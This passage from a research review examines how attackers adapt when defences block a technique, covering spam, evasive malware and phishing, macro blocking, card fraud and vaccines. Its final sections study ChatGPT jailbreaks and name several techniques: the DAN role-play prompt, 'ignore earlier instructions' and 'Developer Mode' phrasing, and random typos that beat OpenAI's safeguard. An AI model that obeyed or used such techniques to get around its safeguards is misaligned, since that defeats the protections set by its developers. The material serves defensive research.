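| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Email address for leaving the mailing list | 2002 | 11% | 0% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer with the name of a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
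| Sending computer named by a row of four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

Spammers would have lost almost nothing by giving up several of the techniques that vanished. An invalid date or message ID, for example, is a fault in the mailing software and does nothing to persuade the reader. But Tim Peters had argued that spammers needed capitals to attract customers, and capitalised subject lines nearly disappeared too. Either capitals attracted fewer customers than he thought, or filters penalised them so heavily that they were no longer worth using.

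The disappearance of unsubscribe addresses fits Graham's fear that filters would first ruin the mailers who claimed to have their recipients' consent. But those mailers may have stopped claiming consent and kept sending mail, rather than given up, and the mail collected by a spam trap can't be used to determine which happened.

Five of the ten techniques with the largest increases concern the name a computer gives when it connects to send mail, probably because spammers were moving to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, many of them in people's homes. Home computers often have names that identify them as such, which a content rule can detect. But spam sent from thousands of these machines is harder to block by its source. Spammers would accept a higher risk from one defence if the change helped them more against another. A technique can therefore spread after a filter is able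 to detect it, even if it has become no better at evading that filter.

The largest increase, from 2% to 11%, was for a rule that appears to mark messages with hardly any stock spam phrases. The few spam messages that Graham's filter missed were also like this, with short neutral text and a link. Of the increases, this one looks most like the spread of an evasive technique, although the rule would also match spam that was short for some other reason.

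### Whether the filters caused the declines

Developers tend to target spam that is already common. Calais Guerra and colleagues noticed that SpamAssassin's rules concentrated on kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the volume. A technique that has just become popular enough to attract a rule is often close to its peak, so it may soon decline even without the rule.

Suppose a sales campaign uses some technique for five half-years, with shares of 2%, 8%, 14%, 8% and 2% of all spam, and then ends. Developers notice the technique when it reaches 14% and publish a rule. The technique's average share is 8% in the three half-years up to the rule and 2.5% in the four after it. This drop of more than two-thirds looks like an effect of the rule, although no spammer in the example has reacted to anything. The wave of spam about Iraqi playing cards in 2003 rose and fell in this way, and a rule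 written at its peak would have seemed very effective.

The same selection explains why each release's new rules matched best in the year it came out. Developers keep the candidate rules that match a lot of current spam, so those rules are bound to do better on that spam than on later spam. Even if spam changed at random, the curves would peak one after another in a similar way. Increases in matches are more informative than decreases, because a technique at its peak should decline whether or not anyone reacts to the rule.

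The increases may be overstated, though. The share before a rule seems to be an average over all the earlier years, so a recently invented technique gets a low figure because the average includes years when nobody used it. Drug names in the sender's name may have been common for some time before the 2009 rule, in which case the jump from 1% to 8% overstates what happened afterwards.

Calais Guerra and colleagues took another decline as support for the view that detection had driven spammers away, but it also began too early for SpamAssassin's rules to have caused it. Pu and Webb had found that the use of HTML to disguise words rose in 2003 and fell slowly from the end of that year. SpamAssassin's rules against it first appeared in release 3.0.0, in 2004. Other filters may have caught the trick first, in which case SpamAssassin's release date is the wrong one to measure from.

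Changes in the traps can look like changes in spam. Guenter writes in his notes to the *SPAM Archive* that one of his traps, a wildcard address, received so much spam during 2006 that he could no longer process his mail properly. He disabled it, so the archive has fewer messages for 2007. Wang, Irani and Pu found the same spike in 5.1 million messages from the archive in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013). According to Guenter, the extra messages were all duplicates of spam he received elsewhere. Duplicates still affect percentages, because a campaign aimed at the wildcard address would be counted many more times in 2006 than in 2007. Release 3.2.0 had its best year in 2006 and its sharp drop in 2007, so part of that drop may come from disabling the trap.

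A trap may also miss something that was obvious elsewhere. In *Today is my 8-year anniversary of fighting spam* (2012), a Microsoft spam analyst recalled an outbreak of image spam in 2006, which put the sales pitch in a picture that text filters couldn't read. It was far larger than any campaign he had seen before, and it faded after most filters had adapted. Yet Wang and colleagues found that messages with image attachments stayed below 5% of the archive in every period. They may have counted embedded pictures differently, or Guenter's addresses may not have been on the lists the image spammers used.

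To test whether a filter caused a technique's decline, researchers need to compare it with an equally common technique that the filter didn't detect. Two tricks used in spam sent to Hotmail come close to allowing this comparison. In 2003, about 5% of that spam disguised words by writing letters as numerical codes, and 7% did so by breaking words up with HTML comments or other invisible tags. Legitimate mail hardly ever encodes ordinary letters, so filters could easily detect the first trick, and by 2004 spammers had stopped using it. The second has many variants, some of them difficult to detect, and its share rose to 15%. Both tricks served the same purpose in the same year at the same provider, so a change of fashion is a poor explanation for the difference. The comparison covers only two techniques, but it is the clearest sign of substitution in the records of spam from these years.

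The six releases could supply many more pairs. Rules from 2007 can identify techniques in 2004 spam that no filter checked for at the time. Researchers could match these techniques with others that had the same share and recent growth but already had a rule against them, then compare how long each kind lasted. Calais Guerra and colleagues did not make this comparison. Another way around the problem is to study a sudden change that affects nearly every target at once, such as Microsoft's blocking of Office macros.

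### How slowly most spammers change

In a talk at MIT in January 2004, Terry Sullivan concluded that spam evolves slowly and called its volatility a myth. His data came from Thomas Juntunen (2004), who wrote on a mailing list for filter developers that he had saved all his spam since late 2000, some 12,000 messages, and run it through SpamAssassin. Sullivan seems to have used only part of this, since Calais Guerra and colleagues give his sample as 2,500 messages. He applied principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping measurements with a few composite ones that keep most of the variation. Two composites kept 86% of it, with 70% in one that didn't change over time and 16% in one that did.

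Skip Montanaro (2004), who worked on the Spambayes filter, replied on the same list that a filter needs to catch more than 99% of spam, and that describing 86% of the variation is a different and probably easier task. The filtering effect strengthens this objection. If a filter stops none of a new kind of spam that makes up 1% of attempts, and 99% of everything else, the new kind can account for about half of what gets through. It would barely affect Sullivan's analysis, and if no rule matched it, it wouldn't appear in his data at all. Sullivan could be right that most spam stays the same, even if the part that matters to a filter's users changes quickly.

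Some features last because the spam is useless without them. Spam that sells something, for example, usually has to tell the reader where to buy it. Webb and colleagues report that 85% to 95% of the messages in SpamArchive contained at least one web address in every month but one over three years. Wang and colleagues studied a longer period and found larger swings, with links becoming less common in 2006 and 2011 and then recovering. The 2006 dip coincides with the outbreak of image spam, and a picture that promotes a product may not need a link in the text.

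In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, a SpamAssassin developer traced the history of one rule to settle an argument about whether publishing a rule makes it ineffective. The rule recognised an unusual format in the line that separates the parts of a message. It matched 17.5% of the project's spam from January 2004 to May 2005, and no legitimate mail. A contributor proposed it in public on 15 May 2004, it entered the public source code the next day, and it reached ordinary users with release 3.0.0 in mid-September.

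Spammers could have learned of the rule by reading the source code or by noticing that their mail had stopped arriving, and these dates distinguish the two. If they had been reading the source code, the rule's matches should have started to fall in May. Matches stayed about level for the four months before the release and then declined very slowly, which fits the second explanation. The rule was still catching a good portion of spam eight months after its release.

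The developer chose this rule to show that some very successful rules last, so it is weak evidence about the average rule. His explanations are more widely useful. He suspected that many spammers used pirated copies of their mailing programs and couldn't get updates. He also thought that spammers cared less about SpamAssassin than about the filters of a provider such as AOL, which stood between them and far more potential customers. The first explanation resembles the slow turnover of exploit kits.

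Spammers put much more effort into the largest targets. They could open Hotmail accounts and send themselves test messages until they understood how to beat the filter. Some techniques worked well on years of old Hotmail spam, but spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment. A SpamAssassin rule, by contrast, could last a year or more. Attackers responding to the defences that hurt them the most could explain this difference. If so, a filter could work well while few people use it and then fail quickly once a big provider adopts it.

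*The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, followed spam and the filter for two years and concluded that the filter's effectiveness had not substantially changed. This could mean either that spammers and the filter's developers adapted at the same pace or that spammers hardly changed. The later study of six releases supports the first explanation, at least over longer periods, because the older rulesets recognised very little of the spam that was most common after 2004. SpamAssassin seems to have stayed effective because its developers kept working on it.

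### Malware that hides from analysis

Antivirus companies receive too many suspicious programs to examine them all by hand, so they run them automatically in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does. Most sandboxes are virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. A malicious program that detects the sandbox can behave harmlessly there and attack only on real computers. This kind of evasion targets the defender's analysis of malware and so delays detection everywhere else.

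*Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that recognises 53 publicly documented evasion techniques and counters many of them, so that the program under analysis keeps running and reveals more of its behaviour. The techniques fall into seven categories and include checks for a debugger (a tool for stepping through a program), a virtual machine or the modest hardware typical of sandboxes, as well as long delays that outlast the analysis. The study covered 183,340 Windows programs, including 9,871 harmless ones for comparison. The yearly trend is based on 100,000 malicious programs, 20,000 from each year, with no malware family making up more than 5% of any year's sample.

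The share that used at least one of the techniques was 32.0% in 2016 and 2017, 29.8% in 2018, 35.8% in 2019 and 40.4% in 2020. The whole increase came in the last two years. Among evasive programs, the average number of techniques rose from 1.7 to 2.1 over the period.

Counting evasion is hard because ordinary programs perform many of the same actions for good reasons. For example, a program may check the mouse pointer's position to open a menu beside it, while malware may check it because the pointer in a sandbox seldom moves. Maffia and colleagues ran 10,000 programs twice, once with a countermeasure on and once with it off or with data that would give the sandbox away. If a program behaved the same way both times, it probably wasn't looking for a sandbox. This happened in about 92% of cases for the four most common techniques, so the study excluded them. Even after that, 8.4% of the harmless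 programs counted as evasive, which gives an idea of the remaining error.

Each year's sample included only programs that at least ten antivirus products had flagged. Malware that evaded them would be missing, so the true share of evasive malware could well be higher. The trend is also uncertain, because antivirus products may have become better at recognising evasive programs between 2016 and 2020. More of those programs would then have entered the sample, and the share would have risen even if malware writers had changed nothing.

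Malware from organised groups that pursue chosen targets, often governments or large companies, was no more evasive than the rest, at 29.6%. This seems odd, since such groups have the most to lose from discovery. One possible reason is that they have the resources to develop their own methods, which a tool built around public techniques wouldn't detect. Ordinary malware writers tend to reuse published code. Some also wrap their programs in a protector, a product that legitimate companies use against piracy and reverse engineering. Maffia and colleagues found that protected malware was more likely to combine several kinds of evasion. A writer who buys a protector may get checks for debuggers without having chosen to use them.

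The mix of techniques also changed. Checks for virtual machines fell to about 20% of recent malware, while checks for debuggers rose to about 80%. These must be shares of the evasive programs, since only 40% of the 2020 sample used any evasion technique. Maffia and colleagues attribute the fall in virtual machine checks to businesses having moved their own servers onto virtual machines. Malware that doesn't run on virtual machines now fails to infect many of its intended targets. The researchers more tentatively attribute the rise in debugger checks to a growing number of professionals who can take malware apart by hand.

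In the first explanation, evasion has a cost, as it does in the models. Suppose that malware with no check for virtual machines loses a share d of its potential victims, because sandboxes reveal it and antivirus products are then updated to block it. Malware with a perfect check avoids this loss but gives up a share v of its victims, those on virtual machines. The check is worthwhile only if v is less than d. As businesses adopted virtual machines, v rose, so the check could stop being worthwhile even if sandboxes remained as dangerous to malware as before. In this case, sandboxes became harder to avoid because the attackers' targets had come to resemble them, without the defenders improving anything.

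### Phishing pages that hide from scanners

People who run phishing sites, which imitate banks and other services to steal passwords, have a similar reason to distinguish victims from automatic scanners. Browser makers and security companies use scanners to check suspicious pages, and warn users away from those they confirm are phishing. Many phishing pages now use cloaking, which shows harmless content to visitors who look like scanners and the fake login page to everyone else.

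In *CrawlPhish* (2021), Penghui Zhang and colleagues examined the code of about 112,000 known phishing sites over 14 months in 2018 and 2019. The share that did their cloaking inside the visitor's browser rose from about 23% to about 34%. The techniques required some action from the visitor, examined the visitor's browser or device, or looked for the behaviour of an automated program. The collection again contains only sites that someone had identified as phishing, so the best-hidden ones are missing.

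Zhang and colleagues also built 150 artificial phishing sites and found that each category of cloaking helped pages avoid detection by browsers. In a separate study with human visitors, the techniques generally didn't deter people. Such cloaking loses the attacker few victims, unlike a check that excludes every virtual machine, and it will remain worthwhile for attackers unless scanners improve.

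## Before-and-after studies of a single defence

Archives seldom show whether a filter caused a technique's decline, because developers tend to target techniques near their peak. A defence with a known starting date makes cause and effect easier to separate. Attackers can't respond to a defence before they have heard of it, so the earlier records show where the trend was heading anyway. If some targets never received the defence, their records show what else was changing at the time. The usual estimate subtracts one change from the other:

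effect = change at protected targets − change at unprotected targets

Substitution can distort this estimate. Suppose two similar websites each suffer 100 successful attacks a month, and only one of them installs a defence. Attacks there fall to 70, and some of the attackers move to the other site, where attacks rise to 115. The formula gives an effect of −45, although the two sites together suffer only 15 fewer attacks than before. Criminologists deal with this by using a third, distant place as the comparison and counting the neighbour's losses against the benefit. A simple way to express those losses is the offset:

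offset = rise in other attacks ÷ fall in blocked attacks

In the example, the offset is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5, so half of the benefit remains. An offset of 1 means that other attacks have cancelled the benefit, and an offset above 1 means that total attacks have risen. The mix of attacks alone isn't enough to calculate the offset. If a blocked technique falls from 90 attacks to 1 while all others fall from 10 to 9, its share drops from 90% to 10%, but total attacks also fall by 90%.

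### Microsoft's block on Office macros

A macro is a small program inside an Office document. For years, criminals emailed documents with malicious macros and persuaded people to click the button that let the macros run. In October 2021, Microsoft announced that it would turn off XL4 macros, an old type specific to Excel. In February 2022, it announced that it would also block VBA macros, the newer type, in files from the internet.

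Microsoft turned XL4 macros off by default in January 2022, according to Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* (2022), and planned to start blocking VBA macros in a preview version of Office in early April. According to its notices to administrators (Microsoft, 2022), the company withdrew the VBA block from its main release channel on 7 July, citing feedback, and announced on 20 July that it was resuming the rollout. Thurrott (2022), in *Yes, Microsoft Will Still Block VBA Macros by Default*, gives 27 July as the restart date. People can still run a blocked macro, but it takes several steps instead of one click.

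The email security company Proofpoint counted the attacks that its researchers had analysed by hand and grouped into campaigns. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that the use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while campaigns with shortcut files rose by 1,675%. Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022) gives the approximate number of campaigns in each month:

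| Technique | October 2021 | June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| VBA macros | Just under 70 | Just over 21 |
| Container files, such as ISO and RAR | About 70 | Close to 200 |
| Shortcut files (LNK) | Under 10 | Just over 70 |

A 1,675% rise to just over 70 campaigns must have started from about four. Campaigns using container files rose by a larger number, although by a far smaller percentage.

Containers became popular because they let attackers get around the block. Windows attaches a label called the Mark of the Web to files from the internet, and Office blocks macros in documents that carry it. A downloaded container gets the label, but the document inside doesn't. Attackers could therefore send the same macro document inside an ISO file, or use the container to deliver a shortcut that launched the malware without a macro. One campaign can belong in two rows of the table, so adding the rows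 would overstate the number of attacks.

### Attackers who moved before the block

Much of the shift happened before the VBA block had reached most users. Sherrod DeGrippo, Proofpoint's head of threat research, told Computer Weekly that attackers had started looking for ways around the block when Microsoft made its announcements, and that its brief withdrawal in July had no notable effect. Attackers who only copied whatever had worked the month before, as in the replicator model, would have kept using macros until their success rate fell, but these attackers acted because they expected it to fall. Criminologists have seen similar behaviour among ordinary offenders and call the early drop in crime an anticipatory benefit.

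The "before" period in a before-and-after study therefore ends at the announcement. Proofpoint's 2022 comparison has no such period because it starts in the month of the first announcement, October 2021. Later Proofpoint figures, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, show almost 700 VBA campaigns in 2021, or about 58 a month, and nearly as many with XL4 macros. October was therefore a fairly busy month, but VBA campaigns in June 2022 were still about 64% below the 2021 monthly average.

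A few large groups can change these counts on their own. XL4 campaigns spiked in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was sending more mail, and fell in April when its activity dropped. But the wider shift involved many groups. At least ten that Proofpoint was tracking had started using shortcut files since February, and more than half of the 15 that used ISO files had started after January. The shift was largely due to established attackers switching methods, although new groups may have joined them.

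Attackers' use of the replacements also fell. Shortcut files peaked in June and September 2022, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft's decision to block macros* (2023). In November, Microsoft fixed part of the weakness that had made ISO files attractive, and prominent criminal groups then used ISO files much less. This second change makes it more likely that attackers were responding to Microsoft, because otherwise the timing would have to be a coincidence both times.

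Other techniques spread in the meantime. HTML smuggling hides encoded malware in a web page attachment and has the victim's browser assemble it. Its use rose sharply between June and October 2022, fell back, and rose again in February 2023. Several groups began using PDF files in December 2022, and OneNote files with embedded scripts spread in early 2023. One group, which Proofpoint calls TA570, had relied almost entirely on macros but began trying as many as six methods in a month.

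Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) reports that macros had almost disappeared from the campaigns it tracked by 2023. After one group adopted a new technique, Proofpoint would see several others using it within weeks or months. Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* (2023) also reports that no single method replaced macros among criminal groups. The constant switching suggests that none of the alternatives worked as reliably as macros had, because a group with an equally good method would have had less reason to keep experimenting.

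All these counts come from a company that sells protection against such attacks. They cover detected campaigns that its staff chose to analyse, and analysts may give more attention to a new file type than to a familiar one. A second vendor also saw macros decline. In their review of 2023, IBM's X-Force researchers reported a 93% year-on-year drop in spam carrying malicious Office macros. Neither company's figures show whether fewer computers became infected.

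### Chip cards and fraud at a distance

Data on payment cards cover a longer period and record losses instead of attempts. British banks began widely issuing chip-and-PIN cards in 2003, and by February 2006 shoppers generally had to use the PIN. The chip is hard to copy, and a thief who steals a card doesn't know the PIN. Neither the chip nor the PIN prevents fraud online or by telephone, where the card number is usually enough to make a purchase.

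The British payments industry publishes its card losses in an annual report, *Fraud The Facts*. The table gives them in millions of pounds.

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 99 | 170 | 48 |
| Cards lost, stolen or intercepted in the post | 187 | 84 | 64 | 53 |
| Purchases online, by phone or by post | 151 | 213 | 328 | 227 |
| All card fraud, including identity theft | 505 | 427 | 610 | 365 |

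Counterfeiting rose again between 2006 and 2008 because cards still had a magnetic strip. Criminals kept copying the strip but used the copies in countries whose shops and cash machines didn't check the chip. Losses abroad rose from about £93 million in 2004 to £230 million in 2008. Using the copies abroad became harder as more countries adopted chips.

The offset depends heavily on the years compared. From 2004 to 2008, losses in the first two rows fell by £83 million while remote fraud rose by £178 million, an offset of about 2.1. From 2004 to 2010, those losses fell by £217 million and remote fraud rose by £76 million, an offset of 0.35. Studies published in 2009 and 2011 could therefore reasonably have reached opposite conclusions about whether the chip had worked.

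The industry's loss figures are good evidence that the mix of fraud changed, but weaker evidence that the chip alone changed it, because Britain had no comparable group of shoppers without the chip. Online shopping was growing anyway, so fraudsters might have moved online even if shops had kept accepting signatures. According to the industry's figures, the value of online shopping rose by 1,077% between 2000 and 2008, while remote fraud rose by 350%. Banks and retailers were also adding checks to online purchases, which probably explains part of the later fall in remote fraud.

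### Metal detectors and other forms of terrorism

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in 1973. William Landes, an economist, found in 1978 that hijackings of American planes had then fallen steeply, but he studied only hijackings. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked what happened to other attacks, using quarterly counts of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. In simplified form, their statistical model treats each type of attack like this:

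attacks this quarter = baseline + influence of recent attacks of every type + c × D

D is 0 before the defence begins and 1 afterwards, so c estimates the immediate change. Each equation includes the recent counts of every type of attack, so a fall in hijackings can also affect the later number of kidnappings. The long-run effect of a defence can therefore differ from c.

Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages. Strengthening embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. According to *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a University of Alabama description of Enders's work, other logistically complex attacks replaced those prevented by metal detectors one for one, which would make the offset about 1.

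*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) combined results from five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by 6.3 per period and other attacks rose by 6.8. The average across all the results was a fall of 0.96 (95% confidence interval −2.91 to 0.998), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

This is weaker evidence of a cancelled benefit than it looks. Most of the studies counted by quarter but one counted by month, so "per period" has no fixed meaning. Four of the five drew on versions of the same chronology, and some of the categories overlap. For example, a bombing that kills someone can count both as a bombing and as an event with deaths. The 0.96 is also an average over types of attack, whereas the change in total terrorism would be the sum of the changes in each type. Lum and colleagues said they combined the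 results for illustration only. Counting incidents also can't show how an assassination compares with the hijacking of a full plane.

A separate study, *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005), found fewer new hijacking attempts after airports introduced metal detectors and checkpoint guards. But when it divided hijackings by motive, it found that the measures it examined had reduced only those unrelated to terrorism. Many hijackers of the period wanted to get to Cuba or collect a ransom, and they had little reason to turn to assassination. If these hijackers account for most of the fall in hijackings, part of the rise in other attacks must have had other causes, such as the political conflicts of the 1970s. The two studies used different data and definitions, so they don't directly contradict each other, but together they make an offset of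 1 doubtful.

Dugan and colleagues also found that hijackings became more frequent after a cluster of earlier ones, but only if those had succeeded. Similarly, players in Tensor Trust copied successful attacks far more often than failed ones.

### Instagram's restricted hashtags

In 2012, Instagram began restricting some hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders, removing certain tags from search and attaching warnings to others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that members of pro-eating-disorder communities had begun to misspell the restricted tags. The misspellings grew more complex over time, and posts that used them drew 15% to 30% more participation.

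The filter matched exact words, so changing one letter took almost no effort and evaded it immediately. But a misspelt tag is harder for strangers to guess, so a community that wants new members loses some who can't find it. Participation might have been higher because the misspellings brought people closer together, or because they selected the most committed members.

Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, examined more than two million posts from the same community and found that spelling variation became more frequent over the years. Newcomers drove much of the change by adopting the spellings furthest from the original words, and posts with such spellings received more likes. Once a tag was different enough to avoid the restriction, misspelling it further did not help it evade the restriction. The restriction started the changes in spelling,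 but the later ones were probably a way of showing membership in the community.

Both studies measured spelling and participation. Neither provides an estimate of the offset, because the restrictions may have kept some people from ever finding the material, and those people left no posts to count.

### Vaccines that target some strains

The pneumococcus is a bacterium that many children carry harmlessly in the nose, but it can invade the body and cause meningitis or severe pneumonia. It has more than 90 types. In 2000, American doctors began vaccinating children against the seven types that caused most of the serious disease. In *Sustained Reductions in Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in the Era of Conjugate Vaccine*, Pilishvili, Lexau and colleagues (2010) compared laboratory-confirmed cases at eight surveillance sites in 1998 and 1999 with those in 2007.

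Disease from the seven types the vaccine targeted fell from 15.5 to 1.0 cases per 100,000 people. Cases from type 19A, which the vaccine didn't cover, rose from 0.8 to 2.7, and those from other uncovered types rose from 6.1 to 7.9. The combined rise of 3.7 offset 26% of the fall of 14.5. Total disease fell by 45%, from 24.4 to 13.5 cases per 100,000. It also fell among adults, who hadn't received the vaccine, because vaccinated children no longer infected them with the targeted types.

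Replacement was much more complete in children's noses. The review *Serotype Replacement in Disease after Pneumococcal Vaccination* (Weinberger, Malley and Lipsitch, 2011) found that other types had largely replaced the vaccine types there, so about as many children carried pneumococcus as before. Disease fell because most of the replacement types were less likely to invade the body. The offset would therefore have been near 1 if measured by counting carriers, compared with the 0.26 found by counting patients.

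Bacteria don't plan or learn, so this replacement required only that the vaccine block some types more than others and that the types compete for space. The vaccine's makers had chosen the most dangerous common types, and the remaining types happened to be milder. Type 19A was a partial exception, and the next vaccine included it. A defender against human attackers can't rely on the remaining attacks being milder.

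### What displacement research on ordinary crime adds

These cases are well known largely because attackers replaced the blocked technique, so they are a poor guide to how often replacement happens. Criminologists have more systematic evidence. They call it displacement when crime moves to another place, time, target, method or offence in response to a defence, and diffusion of benefits when nearby places also become safer.

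Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers's *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009) reviews 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, street lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved. Crime had moved in 26% of them, and the benefits had spread in 27%. Thirteen evaluations had enough data to compare the crime that moved to nearby areas with the crime prevented in the protected area, and the amount that moved was generally smaller.

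The evaluations in the review most often measured displacement to neighbouring streets. They would usually miss a burglar who took up card fraud or drove to another city, so 26% may be too low even for ordinary crime.

Switching should be more common in online attacks than in offline crime. A cybercriminal can buy a new technique in a kit, whereas a burglar has to learn a new neighbourhood himself. Distance also matters little online. Offline, a defence can benefit nearby places partly because offenders don't know exactly where it ends, but an online attacker can find out by testing messages on his own copy of Office.

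A technique that attackers can copy for free isn't necessarily as good as the one it replaces. If container files had worked better than macros all along, attackers would have had reason to move to them before Microsoft's announcement. The blocked technique was probably the best available for many of those who used it, so they probably lose some effectiveness by switching. This reasoning applies to software as well as to burglary, so the finding that displacement is usually partial seems more likely to carry over than the finding that it is uncommon. Displacement may not stay partial over a longer period, though, if attackers improve the replacement or find that it was better than they had assumed.

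### A changed mix and a cancelled benefit

The studies measured different things, and only some of them allow an estimate of the surviving benefit.

| Defence | Change in the mix | Measure of total harm | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro block | VBA campaigns fell by about two-thirds; containers and shortcuts rose | None, only campaigns that a vendor analysed | Unknown for infections |
| Chip cards | Remote fraud rose from 30% of losses in 2004 to 62% in 2010 | Losses in pounds | 2.1 by 2008, 0.35 by 2010, with other causes mixed in |
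| Metal detectors | Fewer hijackings, more kidnappings and assassinations | Number of incidents, with overlapping categories | Perhaps about 1, but disputed |
| Hashtag restrictions | More frequent and more complex misspellings | None | Unknown |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | Targeted types fell from 64% of disease to 7% | Cases of serious disease | 0.26 |

The vaccine caused one of the largest changes in the mix but kept about three-quarters of its benefit. Card fraud is the clearest example of how misleading the mix can be. Between 2008 and 2010, total British card fraud losses fell by 40% and remote losses fell by 31%. Because remote losses fell more slowly, their share of the total rose from 54% to 62%, which on its own would suggest that substitution was getting worse.

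## Records of jailbreak attempts on deployed chatbots

Most public data on real jailbreaks comes from 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. It can show how jailbreaks changed while a developer was blocking them, because the same prompts circulated widely and OpenAI released dated versions of its model that researchers could test later. Developers have since replaced the models that people were attacking, so the data doesn't measure how well current chatbots resist jailbreaks.

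*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts, nearly all posted on Reddit, Discord or prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The collection shows which techniques people shared, but not the mix of attacks that chatbots received, because thousands of people may have used one prompt and nobody another.

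The researchers grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families, of which 11 had at least nine members. The most widespread was DAN, short for "do anything now", which told ChatGPT to play a character without rules. It appeared on Reddit in January 2023, reached other forums about a month later and stopped spreading after October. A second family, from February, combined several tricks, such as telling the model to ignore earlier instructions and claiming that "Developer Mode" was on. Its prompts averaged 934 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 426 for DAN.

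Jailbreak prompts grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released models with stronger security. Attackers may have been lengthening their prompts to get past the new defences, though longer prompts didn't clearly work better. The correlation between length and success on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was 0.156, which is not statistically significant. Length may have helped more against later versions, which this test didn't cover. The sources of the prompts also changed, from mostly Reddit and Discord until August to more than three-quarters websites from September. Prompts on the websites may have been longer for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's security.

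### Who copied what

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept revising and posting prompts for more than 100 days. By late 2023, some users were packaging jailbreaks with a model and offering the result on a website, much as sellers of exploit kits do. A few suppliers could therefore have strongly influenced what everyone else tried.

A small family of prompts typically lasted 42 days and reached two sources, while a large one lasted 208 days and reached seven. Shen and colleagues suggest that prompts spread because they work, and their tests partly support this. On the March version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the large families succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 64.4% for a sample from the smaller families. But 27% of the prompts from large families succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of those sampled from smaller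 families. Users may have cared more about finding a prompt that almost never failed than about the average.

Users of one family of jailbreak prompts that began on Discord asked one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. The prompts took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. A developer who watched only public forums would have learned of the technique months after it appeared.

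### The November 2023 update

Shen and colleagues tested the prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, using 390 questions that OpenAI's policy barred the model from answering. They took five prompts from each of the 11 large families and 129 from the smaller ones. The table gives the average success rates.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | With a prompt from a large family | With a prompt from a smaller family |
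|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The rate for the question alone is high because the policy also covered subjects such as legal and financial advice, which the model often gave anyway. The June update had little effect on the jailbreaks, but after the November update, 39 of the 55 prompts from large families succeeded less than 10% of the time. Adding a well-known jailbreak now worked much less often than asking the question alone. The November version refused even to work out 1 + 1 when the request included one of these prompts. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreaks themselves.

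This safeguard created selection pressure against popular prompts. The large families had worked slightly better than the smaller ones in March and June, but worse in November. Three prompts from the smaller families, two from Discord and one from a website, still succeeded more than 80% of the time. If people had used all 129 sampled prompts equally often, the safeguard would have filtered out enough of the others to raise these three from at most 3.6% of the successes in March to at least 11% in November.

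Users could also have evaded the safeguard with very little work. When Shen and colleagues put random typos in 5% of the words, the average success rate of the prompts from large families rose from 10.3% to 38.8%. With typos in 10% of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. They usually needed fewer than ten attempts to find a variant that beat the original. But the researchers made these variants themselves, and their collection ended less than two months after the update, so it can't show whether users learned the same trick.

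The end of DAN doesn't settle whether defences change the mix of attacks. Shen and colleagues thought OpenAI's patches might explain it, but DAN stopped spreading before the November version came out, and the June version had still let most jailbreaks through. OpenAI may have changed the ChatGPT website before it released the version that researchers tested. People may also have tired of a prompt that had been around for nine months.

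### A detector that ages

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and ran it on the rest. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

Most of this series is simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are based on just 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on whether a jailbreak worked. Piet and colleagues drew ten prompts at random for each day. They weighted half of the draws towards the prompts with the most net votes, assuming that novices use well-known prompts, and the other half towards those gaining votes fastest, assuming that experienced users follow trends. They then added a separate harmful request to each drawn prompt. About 900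 more jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, after extensive relabelling.

Nobody knows how closely actual use followed the votes. Because 76 texts account for three-quarters of the jailbreaks, the rise in misses could have come from one or two unfamiliar prompts becoming popular.

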